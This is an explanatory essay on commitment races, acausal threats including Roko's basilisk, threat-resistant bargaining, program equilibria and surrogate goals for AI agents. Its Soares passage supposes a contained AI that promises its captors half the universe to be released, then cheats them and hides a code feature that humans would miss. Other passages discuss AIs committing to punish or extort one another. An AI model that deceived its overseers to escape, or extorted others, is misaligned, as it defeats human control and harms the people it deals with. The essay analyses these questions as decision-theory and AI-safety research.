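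If each side wants the other to adapt, each has a reason to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. The agent who commits first can therefore largely control the other. Who counts as first depends less on timing than on knowledge, since an agent is too late once it has learned of the other's commitment and lets this affect its own.

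The baron and the countess can get into such a race if he can commit to blackmailing her, she can commit to never paying, and neither can see whether the other has already committed.

| | Countess has not committed | Countess has committed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baron has not committed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Baron has committed | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Committing is a good bet for the baron if he thinks there is less than a 9% chance that the countess has already committed. If she waits, she expects him to find her uncommitted and take 10 from her. If she commits, she is safe unless he committed before learning that she had, so committing is a good bet for her if she thinks the chance of that is below 10%. Suppose each thinks the other is slow and puts the risk at 5%. Both commit, she refuses, and he reveals the affair. Both lose 100, even though each made a reasonable bet.

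Kokotajlo is mainly worried about advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by rewriting their own code. He imagines two that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

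Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may fail to avoid this, because they face pressure to commit before they have had time to become wise. They would all benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each benefits from committing a little sooner than the others. He thinks people seldom get into fights of this kind partly because they are bad at binding themselves. For example, a friend of his used to tell her parents as a toddler that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but she had no way to commit herself to it. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to take them seriously.

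### Can both sides avoid the race?

Some of Armstrong's readers doubted that it matters who commits first. One argued that a program's source code already determines how it will respond to every threat, so the program gains nothing by hurrying to commit. Another thought that an agent that wishes it had committed earlier should act as if it had. The countess could then refuse even if she had never considered blackmail before the baron's demand arrived. But the baron can also act as if he had committed long ago, and then they both lose 100.

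*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argues that a superintelligent AI (ASI) has no need to hurry to commit. Each side can think for as long as it likes about what to demand, provided it decides before looking at the other's commitment. Each knows that the other is also deciding without looking, so both have a reason to ask for about half of what is at stake.

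Their demands may still overlap slightly, so the post proposes graded punishments. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other receives above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The second part of the punishment discourages greed. Without it, someone could demand 70% in the hope of meeting an opponent who asks for only 30%, knowing that a tougher opponent would still leave him with 49%.

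The loss is small in this example because the demands are almost compatible. Under the same rule, two sides that each demanded 55% would get 35% each, and two that each demanded 60% would get only 20% each. Graded punishment therefore works well for agents who already have similar ideas of a fair share. It would help Kokotajlo's two AI systems much less if their formulas gave very different answers.

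A few days later, the post's author added that the argument might have a fatal flaw. An agent that has committed to resisting unfair demands could do better by making an exception for opponents who committed before they could have known about it. The exception would spare the agent some pointless fights and would not seem to encourage unfair demands, because it covers only opponents it could not have influenced. But if everyone made this exception, agents that rushed to commit without thinking would win after all.

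One commenter replied that refusing an inflexible opponent punishes the earlier decision to become inflexible. If people often made themselves inflexible and hid it, others would learn to suspect every inflexible opponent and refuse them all. The author thought this might better explain why races would end fairly, but was not sure. The explanation works only if agents can foresee, before they bind themselves, at least roughly how others will treat them.

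Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment could also help. A reader of Armstrong's post proposed that the countess should refuse anyone who would have left her alone had she been firmly committed to refusing. She should pay anyone who would have threatened her regardless, unless someone had deliberately made them that way. If she could apply this rule without error, she would pay a baron who truly didn't know her policy when he committed, and lose 10 instead of 100. But the baron would then have a reason to avoid finding out her policy, just as a target may leave its letters unopened to avoid learning of a threat.

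A waiting period would prevent some honest mistakes. The baron and the countess could each announce a commitment that becomes binding only after a month. If they saw that their commitments clashed, either could withdraw. But each would prefer the other to withdraw, and might hold out until the last day. They could avoid this with a rule that cancels both commitments if they clash, leaving them at 0 each. The countess would gladly agree to this in advance. The baron would agree only if he thought she was likely to commit as well, since he can expect to gain 10 if she doesn't.

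Targets may have one advantage over threateners, because they can often help each other by refusing together. A baron who has already lost 100 because one countess refused him is less likely to threaten another. But some threateners can cooperate too, and targets who expect others to refuse may quietly pay. If both sides still commit to incompatible policies, they can only hope to make the punishment itself less destructive, which is the aim of proposals known as safe Pareto improvements.

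## Can the argument from commitment hold between agents with no causal contact?

The baron can hand the countess a letter, and she can find out whether he has vowed to burn down his palace. Some writers have asked whether an agent could threaten a target it had no way to reach. The two might live so far apart that not even light could travel between them, or the target might die before the threatener exists. Each would have to work out what the other is like and act on that. *Acausal bargaining* means reaching terms or making threats through each agent's model of the other.

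### How a choice can matter where it has no effects

A revolutionary government that punishes informers cannot cause anyone to have kept quiet years earlier. But suppose people could tell from the revolutionaries' pamphlets how harshly they would govern. Fewer people would then have informed on harsh revolutionaries than on lenient ones. The pamphlets would have caused this difference, and they came from the same character as the later decision to punish.

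Two agents' choices can also be correlated because they reason alike. An example on LessWrong is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a player faces an exact copy of itself. Whatever the copy does, the player gets more by defecting, so causal decision theory recommends defecting, and both end up with $1. But a player who knows its copy will make the same move can rule out the outcomes in which they differ. It then gets $10 by cooperating or $1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

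The copy doesn't have to be exact. Suppose that, whichever move a player makes, its partner makes the same one with probability *s*. Cooperating is then worth 10*s* on average and defecting is worth *s* + 15(1 − *s*), so cooperating is better if *s* is above 62.5%. The probability has to hold for both moves, so it isn't enough that the players usually do the same thing. If 90% of people cooperate whatever their partner is like, most pairs will match, but a defector will still meet a cooperator nine times in ten and get $13.60 on average, compared with $9 for cooperating.

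Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning even for copies. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a defence of cooperating with distant agents who reason similarly, argues against their theory using the case of a near-copy. One reader objected that the theory's advice being unintuitive to some people hardly shows that the theory is wrong. Schwarz also takes the causal side. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where both are transparent, because this guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. On that view, an agent has no reason to carry out an acausal threat, however well a distant target predicted the agent's choice.

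Prediction is much the same as similarity when the target predicts the threatener by running its program. The target is then running something like a copy of the threatener, and the copy reaches the same decision as the original. But if the threatener also runs the target's program, each simulation has to contain a simulation of the agent running it, and the nesting never ends.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *Acausal normalcy* that agents could avoid this by proving things about each other, which also takes much less computing. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove that we would both cooperate if our cooperation were provable". This sounds circular, but a theorem called Payor's Lemma shows that it leads to cooperation:

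1. If both programs cooperate, it is trivially true that they would cooperate if their cooperation were provable.
2. So anyone who had a proof that they cooperate could turn it into a proof of the condition in their rule.
3. Both programs cooperate if they can prove that condition. So if their cooperation is provable, they cooperate.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is the condition itself, and the programs can prove it by going through these steps. They therefore cooperate.

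The proof works because both programs follow a rule that allows it. An agent facing a threat does not want to help the threatener in this way, and can follow a different rule.

### What an acausal threat needs

A threat without causal contact can succeed only under three conditions:

- The target models the threatener well enough for its choice to depend on what the threatener would really do.
- The threatener can tell that the target's choice depends on this.
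- The target is the kind of agent that gives in.

An ordinary threatener can do something about all of these. It can show the target its weapons, watch how the target reacts, and look for a more timid victim. A threatener that cannot reach its target has to hope that the target has worked out the threat unaided, and must then judge how well the target did.

Targets that do not meet the conditions are unresponsive. In the running game, punishing every attacker is the better policy only if more than 3 in 13 targets (about 23%) are responsive. If half of all possible targets could model the threatener well enough, and 40% of those would give in, only 20% would be responsive, so even an updateless threatener would have no reason to punish.

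### Alice, Bob and Roko's argument

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted the best-known argument that such a threat could work. LessWrong explains it with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob doesn't exist yet, but Alice has his complete program and is certain that someone will run it one day. If she leaves him a large sum of money, the program will do something she would like, and if she doesn't, it will do something she would hate. She can read this in the code, so she seems to have a reason to leave the money.

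The payoffs of the running game fit this story if keeping the money takes the place of attacking.

If Bob is a causal decision theorist, he will not punish her, because by the time he exists she has already left the money or kept it. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps the money. Bob also comes into existence too late to press a button that makes punishment automatic. Even if he could rewrite his own program, he would have a causal reason to make himself carry out threats only against people who had not yet chosen.

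An updateless Bob would compare policies instead. Alice bases her prediction on his program, so if he had a policy of punishing, she would foresee it and leave the money. He would then get 0, rather than the −10 he would get without that policy. He therefore seems to have a reason to be a punisher, even though he cannot affect her.

Roko put a powerful future AI in Bob's place and living people in Alice's. He supposed that the AI would pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Such an AI would want to have been created as soon as possible because it could do so much good. Roko suggested that it might therefore commit itself to punishing people who knew about the risk of human extinction but did not give all their disposable income to reducing it. He thought the AI would single out those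 who had considered this argument, since they were more likely to predict what it would do.

Roko meant this as a reason not to build an AI with that goal. His argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument was supposed to put people at risk.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* stresses that most other LessWrong users did not accept the argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which spread the idea further and convinced many outsiders that the site's users believed it. He later said he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some other version of the argument might work and saw no benefit to anyone in hearing about it.

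### Punishing for nothing

In his fullest reply, in 2014, Yudkowsky said the most obvious difficulty is that a future agent gains nothing by carrying out the threat, because the future cannot cause the past. This is the waste argument. Yudkowsky pointed out that it relies on causal decision theory, and that most arguments for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma also count against it. He had proposed a theory that recommends cooperating, so he could not depend on this argument.

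An updateless agent accepts only a weaker version, in which punishing is a waste if the policy would not have changed what the target did. For Roko's AI, the possible gain from each target is also small, because one person's donations would make little difference to when it was built. Suppose a person's help is worth 1 to the AI instead of 10, and it still loses 3 by punishing someone. More than three-quarters of targets would then have to be responsive for the policy to benefit the AI. But a very powerful AI might lose much less by punishing people. If it lost only 0.01 each time, just under 1% of targets would have to be responsive, so the loss from punishing cannot by itself rule out the threat.

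### Being believed without punishing

Yudkowsky's next objection, which does not depend on causal decision theory, is that an AI able to influence people through their expectations would most like them to expect punishment, and then not to punish them. He compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, where a player's best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates.

Whether Bob can get away with this depends on how Alice forms her beliefs. The table gives Bob's payoff, assuming she leaves the money if she expects punishment.

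| How Alice predicts Bob | Bob would punish | Bob would not punish |
|---|---:|---:|
| She reads his code correctly | 0 | −10 |
| She expects punishment whatever his code is | 0 | 0 |
| She expects no punishment whatever his code is | −13 | −10 |

Bob does better as a punisher only if Alice reads his code correctly. If she would fear him whether or not he was a punisher, he gets the money either way. He would do slightly worse as a punisher if there were any chance that she would keep the money by accident. An updateless Bob who knew that Alice was only guessing would therefore choose not to punish.

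A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a post by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, asked why an AI would not punish people if this made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. It might, if punishing them used few enough resources, but its actual policy would have to be what made them more likely to cooperate. A person frightened by the idea of a punishing AI would be equally frightened if every future AI were going to leave her alone, so her fear gives none of them a reason to punish her.

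### What a human being can know about a future AI

Alice has Bob's code and knows that it is his, but nobody has the code of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought that no one on Earth, including himself, knew enough to become a target for this kind of blackmail, even if he were trying to. Raemon says that a human who vaguely imagines a future AI isn't simulating it in enough detail to make a specific deal with it. He wrote his post because about once a month a new user came to the site worried about such threats. He doubts that further argument helps people caught in a loop of anxiety, and suggests that they find something else to think about, see friends or talk to a therapist.

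Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, makes a similar point about promises. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and offers its captors half the universe if they release it. They look at its code, which they only partly understand, and estimate a 50% chance that it will keep its word. An expected quarter of the universe seems better than anything they could hope for from the next AI, so they let it out.

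An AI that intended to cheat could have looked the same to them, and they would have released it for the same reason. The AI would therefore give up half the universe by keeping its promise, without having made its release any more likely. So it cheats them, even if it would cooperate with its own copy.

Even if the captors are better than chance at telling trustworthy AIs from untrustworthy ones, Soares thinks what matters to this AI is whether they would have noticed if its own later decision had been different. The AI could even hide a feature in its code that advanced aliens would notice and humans would miss, then keep its bargains with the aliens and cheat the humans.

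Handing over even a single star system, about a trillionth of a trillionth of the resources within the superintelligence's reach, would be worthwhile if the chance that its captors' choice had depended on it were greater than that fraction. Soares guesses that a superintelligence could become confident that the chance was smaller, for instance by examining records of which parts of its code they had looked at.

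The same applies to threats. In the running game, if half of all people would give in to an AI that punishes, punishing is the better policy only if fewer than 35% would give in to one that doesn't. People who can't tell the two apart would give in to both at the same rate, so punishing is not the better policy with them. Someone who helps an AI because there might be a 1% chance of punishment is making the same kind of guess as Soares's captors, and an AI gains nothing by making the guess come true.

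*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, objects that a person doesn't have to model a superintelligent mind in full, because most of it has no bearing on whether the AI would punish anyone, and the argument for punishing is simple enough for a human to understand. Predicting one decision can indeed be much easier than predicting everything an agent does. For example, a person who knows arithmetic can predict what a calculator will display for 7 × 8 without knowing how its circuits work.

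But we can do this because we already know that the device is a working calculator. To predict the AI, a person would have to know that this simple argument determines what it does. An AI might consider the argument and reject it because it has a better use for its resources, or because it expects people to ignore threats. A person can understand the argument without knowing which kind of AI will exist. Critch's proofs have the same limitation, since the programs in the example can read each other's code.

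One can also just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for giving in to threats from other AIs. Someone with no evidence about which AI is more likely has no reason to obey either one. This reply and the one from ignorance hold whether the AI is causal or updateless, because they depend on what the target knows.

### Ignoring threats and accepting trades

A better-informed target would need another defence. In 2010, Yudkowsky proposed that agents should "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". Such a trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never considered each other, whereas blackmail is meant to leave the target worse off.

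Suppose Alice follows this policy and Bob knows it. If he threatens her, she keeps the money. He then gets −13 if he punishes her and −10 if he doesn't, so he gains nothing from being a punisher. But he can offer to do something worth 5 to her if she leaves him the money. She prefers this to the 4 she would get by keeping it, so she leaves it, and he ends up with −5. An updateless Bob then keeps his side of the bargain, although she is long dead, because she would not have left the money if his program were one that would cheat her.

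If Alice refuses to give in, the reasoning that seemed to make Bob punish her therefore leads him to trade with her instead. This reply works against an updateless Bob even when Alice can read his code perfectly. But it assumes that Bob adapts his policy to hers. He could instead resolve to punish her whatever her policy is and expect her to adapt, which is the difficulty Dai found with the cheat and his victim. According to LessWrong, nobody has yet formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail or shown when the newer decision theories would give in.

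Soares considers a threat that humans might make against an AI. If they survived its arrival, they could run many copies of it and give the copies low rewards unless it had agreed to share the universe. They would hope that the AI, unsure whether it was one of the copies, would agree. Soares thinks an AI that ignores threats would ignore this one too. The people making the threat justify it by saying that it might work, so they have no reason to carry it out against an AI that they know will not give in.

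Even if the threateners might be stubborn enough to do it anyway, Soares expects the AI to refuse, because otherwise other agents could exploit it by making themselves equally stubborn. He admits that this depends on whom the AI expects to meet. If nearly all threateners were stubborn by nature and nobody imitated them, giving in might be the better policy, as it was for a countess whose blackmailers were mostly unresponsive.

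### When AI systems can model one another

Wei Dai agrees that acausal threats between humans and AI systems probably don't work. But in a comment on Raemon's post, he wrote that he was "pretty worried" about what would happen once advanced AI existed, whether or not its goals were good for humanity. The argument that such threats fail against humans would no longer apply, because the targets would then be AI systems.

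An advanced AI might be able to read another's code, or work out how a distant AI built on similar principles would decide. It could then tell whether the other AI would really punish or was only pretending. If both AIs were updateless, the argument that punishment is wasteful would not stop them from carrying it out. A target would have to rely on its policy of ignoring threats, and nobody has yet made that reply precise.

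Dai suspects that human decisions have too many other influences, such as temperament and moral intuitions, for one person's choice to be closely linked to another's in this way. Powerful agents could choose decision procedures that are easier to reason about, which would help them cooperate but could also start a commitment race. An AI that suspects another is modelling it may commit itself to terms in its own favour.

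An AI could protect itself by not modelling anyone who might threaten it, much as people avoid a threat by leaving their letters unopened. Humans lose little by ignoring distant superintelligences, since they probably can't trade with them, but an AI that could trade would have more to lose. With the payoffs used for Alice, the target gains 1 by accepting a trade and loses 4 by giving in to a threat. An AI that gives in to every threat it understands should therefore model other agents only if more than four in five of them are offering trades. One that reliably ignores threats can model others more freely, but it will still suffer if some of them punish it regardless.

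The ability to keep a promise when doing so is disadvantageous is also hard to separate from the ability to carry out a threat in the same circumstances. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses this for AI agents that interact causally. Such agents may have trouble trusting one another, and a means of binding themselves would help them cooperate, but it could also make extortion easier. Others may believe a commitment only if no human can override it, which gives people a reason to hand over more control to the AI. A developer could leave out the ability to make commitments, but the AI would then be a less reliable partner.

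Critch is more hopeful because he thinks an advanced civilisation would deal with a society of distant agents rather than a single threatener. These agents could agree on norms and refuse to trade with those who break them. A threatener might then lose more from this boycott than it could gain by extortion. But the others would have to recognise it as a threatener and expect enough agents to join the boycott, and they too could learn this only by modelling one another.

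Dai thinks that fully understanding acausal threats requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from superintelligent AI. AI may not be good at this kind of philosophy by the time it needs to be. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of AI systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, an AI may be able to model its rivals in detail before it has worked out which of their threats to ignore.

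## What does costly punishment do to bargaining, and can its cost be avoided?

A threat can change the terms of an agreement even if nobody carries it out. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, two people each own $10,000, and one has a button that would destroy all of the other's money and $500 of her own. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. He would rather pay even $9,000 than lose everything, and she would rather accept $1 than press the button. The threat alone doesn't determine how much he pays, so they have to bargain.

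### Nash's model of threats

The mathematician John Nash had already proposed a solution for bargains in which both parties know what each will get if they fail to agree, an outcome called the *disagreement point*. His solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. If they are dividing money and care only about the amount, they split the gains from agreement equally.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended this to bargaining in which the parties can make threats. Each party first commits to a threat, and the two threats together set the disagreement point from which they bargain.

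The table applies this to the button. In the last row, the target also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the target's own. If the target had already lost everything, pressing it would put him in debt.

| If talks fail | Disagreement point (threatener, target) | Agreement (threatener, target) | Target pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody presses a button | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,000, $10,000 | $0 |
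| The threatener presses hers | $9,500, $0 | $14,750, $5,250 | $4,750 |
| Both press their buttons | $7,500, −$1,000 | $14,250, $5,750 | $4,250 |

In the second row, an agreement saves $10,500, so each party gets $5,250 more than at the disagreement point. Nobody presses anything, but the target still loses $4,750.

In this example, a threat is worth half the difference between the harm it would do to the other party and its cost to the person making it. The scandal would cost the baron and the countess 100 each, so his threat to reveal the affair is worth nothing. If he also vowed to burn down his palace, he would have so much more to lose than the countess that he would end up paying her 450. The vow seemed harmless earlier only because he was sure she would give in.

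If we treat the payoffs in the running game as money, we can also calculate what readiness to punish is worth. Suppose the target commits to attacking unless the threatener pays it not to. If the threatener would not punish an attack, the disagreement point is −10 for the threatener and 4 for the target. Peace saves them 6 in total, and they split this equally if the threatener pays 7. If the threatener is committed to punishing, the disagreement point is −13 and −5, and an equal split lowers the payment to 4. Being ready to punish is therefore worth 3 to the threatener, even though it never has to punish.

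All this assumes that each party must carry out its threat if talks fail. Nash recognised that a party usually wouldn't want to, so something has to compel it. If nothing does, and the target knows that the threatener is a causal decision theorist with no reputation to protect, he can ignore the button and pay nothing. If she is an updateless agent and he can predict her, her policy may bind her as an enforcer would. Nash's model shows how much a commitment to punish is worth, but not whether a rational agent can make one without an enforcer.

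### Bargaining as if nobody could threaten

Gauthier thought that threats should not affect the terms. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he says that a person may not start bargaining from an advantage gained by making others worse off than they would have been without him, unless he did so to avoid becoming worse off himself. The person with the button therefore has to bargain from a starting point of $10,000 each, and the target pays nothing.

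Gauthier describes a society in which masters beat slaves to make them work. Both groups would gain if the masters stopped the beatings and the slaves kept working willingly. But the deal looks good to the slaves only compared with the beatings, and Gauthier thinks they would have no reason to keep it once they were free.

He excludes threats partly because a rational threatener would not carry them out. Like his 1994 test, this reason won't persuade someone who judges policies from an earlier standpoint.

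His other reason is that threats are collectively bad, so rational agents would give them up if others did. Suppose talks fail 5% of the time, the threatener then presses the button, and neither party yet knows who will have it. Allowing threats costs each party about $260 on average, so both would agree to a ban. But once the threatener knows the button is hers, she expects nearly $14,500 if she can threaten and $10,000 if she can't. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the same point more generally. Agents have an interest in making extortion harder while they don't know which side of it they will be on, but this may change once they are confident they will only ever threaten others.

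A party that gains by making threats has no reason to accept Gauthier's starting point unless others would refuse to deal with it if it didn't. The target can commit to refusing any bargain that takes the button into account, but the threatener can commit to pressing the button, which puts them back in a commitment race.

*Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost* (2022), by the LessWrong contributor Diffractor, is a more mathematical attempt and introduces the ROSE value. An earlier bargaining solution, Adam and Ehud Kalai's CoCo value, determines payoffs through contests in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus its opponent's. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that the CoCo value therefore rewards threats that hurt the opponent more than the threatener, as Nash's model does. Under the ROSE value, giving one party the option to destroy the other's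 payoff does not change the terms, however much it could destroy.

This requires the parties to distinguish destroying something from refusing to hand it over. One reader imagined a baker who has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Throwing it away would only hurt the customer, so the ROSE value would give the baker about a cent for it. He could get a better price by making a deal before he baked the loaf, when refusing would still save him the cost of the ingredients. *Factors of extortion scenarios* has the same problem, because its definitions of trade and extortion depend on a "default option" that is often unclear.

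The ROSE value can also allow several solutions to one bargaining problem, and another reader asked what would stop the parties from using threats to get the one they liked best. Diffractor acknowledged that conditional threats were still a problem and later described a replacement that provably avoided them but needed a lot more work. Even a perfect solution of this kind would help only if both parties chose to use it. Diffractor hoped that an agent could at least ensure its opponents gained nothing by behaving badly.

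### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described another way to enforce commitments. Players submit computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the others' code before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this program CliqueBot. If both submit it, each gets $10 with the payoffs used earlier. A player who submits anything else gets at most $1, because the other player's CliqueBot defects. The instruction to defect against other programs is a punishment clause. It never takes effect in equilibrium, but without it each player could gain by submitting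 a program that always defects.

Punishment clauses can sustain many other outcomes. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Tennenholtz showed that a game's program equilibria are its individually rational outcomes, meaning those in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

Suppose the players in the running game can also make payments. The threatener can guarantee itself −10 by not punishing, and the target can guarantee itself 0 by refraining. Programs can then sustain any payment from the threatener to the target between 0 and 10. For a payment of 9, the threatener's program pays if it recognises the target's program, and otherwise pays nothing and punishes any attack. The target's program refrains if it recognises the threatener's, and otherwise attacks. These programs enforce extortion with the same kind of clause that enforces cooperation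 in the prisoner's dilemma. If the threatener submits a different program, it gets at most −10 instead of −9, and if the target does, it gets at most 0 instead of 9.

Bad outcomes can also remain equilibria without punishment clauses. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that players can reproduce any ordinary equilibrium with programs that always take the same action, whatever their input. So in equilibrium, both players in the prisoner's dilemma can still defect, and the target in the running game can attack a threatener that never punishes.

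CliqueBot is fragile because a single extra space in the other program's code would make it defect. A more flexible program cooperates with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its decision. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average because one eventually cooperates without running a simulation. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and the simulations would multiply faster than they ended.

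Reading each other's programs doesn't tell the players which equilibrium to aim for. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their clients. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both clients get 0. Each client might submit a program that always insists on that client's favourite slot, expecting the other's program to give in. Both would then get 0, even though the programs could read each other perfectly.

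### Threatening something harmless

If nobody can prevent every failed threat, the parties might still reduce the damage. A *surrogate goal* is a new goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

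In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who fears death threats and makes herself care as much about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as about staying alive. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She might still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

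The target in the button example could send an agent to bargain for him and give it a surrogate goal, making it care as much about keeping a certain red lamp off as about keeping his $10,000. If lighting the lamp also costs the threatener $500, she can threaten to light it and demand the same $4,750 as before. When talks fail, she lights the lamp and he keeps his money. If talks fail 5% of the time, this saves him $500 on average. She still pays $500 each time she carries out the threat, so a surrogate goal doesn't answer the waste argument.

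Baumann lists several conditions for this to work:

- The new goal must not interfere with the agent's ordinary conduct. Platinum spheres of that size are so rare that caring about them makes no difference unless somebody makes a threat.
- The threatener should not be able to hit both goals at once. Someone whose surrogate goal was to prevent murder would gain nothing, because a death threat would still serve.
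- The threatener has to believe that the agent has the new goal. An agent that has already adopted one has a reason to hide it, so it is easier to announce the change beforehand.
- Threatening the new goal should be about as attractive as threatening the old one. If it is less attractive, threateners lose by the change and may punish people for making it. If it is more attractive, there will be more extortion.

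The last condition is hard to meet when the parties have private information. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that one of them will usually not know exactly how the two threats compare. For example, the threatener might know of an easy way to destroy the target's money that the target has never heard of.

Baumann also discusses Yudkowsky's objection that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its goals again. Once it really cares about spheres, it has reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal. Baumann thinks the agent could commit to keeping its current goals. He adds that an updateless agent would not need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of treating threats to make spheres as seriously as threats to its life.

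In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models such a goal. Their 101 scenarios paired an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, with a threat to burn the same amount of money. They wanted models to give in to both kinds equally often. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a method that used three separate prompts. In the first step, the model checked whether the text contained a threat to burn money. In the second, it rewrote this as an ordinary threat, and in the third, it responded to the rewritten version under a prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals.

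The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The experiments used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so newer ones may well behave differently. The experiments also tested only how the target responds, not whether a real threatener would believe that the model cared about burning money.

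### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't have to predict how that bargaining would have gone.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with an example of two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to send an army to demand the desert or leave it to the other country. If both send armies, they go to war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to decide whether to demand the desert without sending an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem and should make the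 same choices, but a clash no longer kills anyone. Each country's instruction takes effect only if the other gives the matching one, since otherwise one could send an army while the other sent none.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a numerical example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede. Conceding is always worse for him than swerving, so he never does it.

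| | Second player dares | Second player swerves | Second player concedes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First player dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First player swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Before playing, the two players agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and to let what they write determine how they play the real game. Unless both write "dare", the second player concedes and the first gives him part of the 8 she receives.

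| | Second player writes "dare" | Second player writes "swerve" |
|---|---:|---:|
| First player writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First player writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If she writes "dare" and he writes "swerve", for example, she pays him 3 and keeps 5. If both write "dare", they draw lots, then both dare in the real game with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. This gives each −2 on average.

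Each payoff in the second table is half the matching payoff in the first, plus 2.5. This makes some outcomes better for each player and none worse, without changing either player's incentives. In both games, a player maximizing expected payoff should dare only if the other player's probability of daring is below 1/6. Two players who each expect to win at Chicken can therefore both accept the new game without giving up the advantage they expect.

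Making a clash less harmful could make clashes more common. If the players changed only the payoff for a clash, from −9 to −2, it would be worth daring whenever the other player was less than 40% likely to dare. The written game therefore has to keep some of the danger to leave the players' choices unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by having the representatives dislike a clash that does the countries no harm.

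Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can destroy some of their own payoff or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write. Such contracts make an improvement possible in almost any game that isn't a pure contest over a fixed total. In randomly generated games, improvements were much more frequent and larger when the players could pay each other. The earlier *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) deals with promises that the players can check only after the game, such as promises to disarm. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to an outsider who must choose which game two people will play and can't predict which equilibrium they would reach.

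### When would both sides accept?

Two parties can each be afraid to accept an agreement that would benefit both. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes three worries in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Someone known to accept an improvement may face tougher demands from others who also accept it, because a clash would now harm those others less. They may also face tougher demands from people who don't accept it. And the two sides may insist on different improvements, which brings back the original problem.

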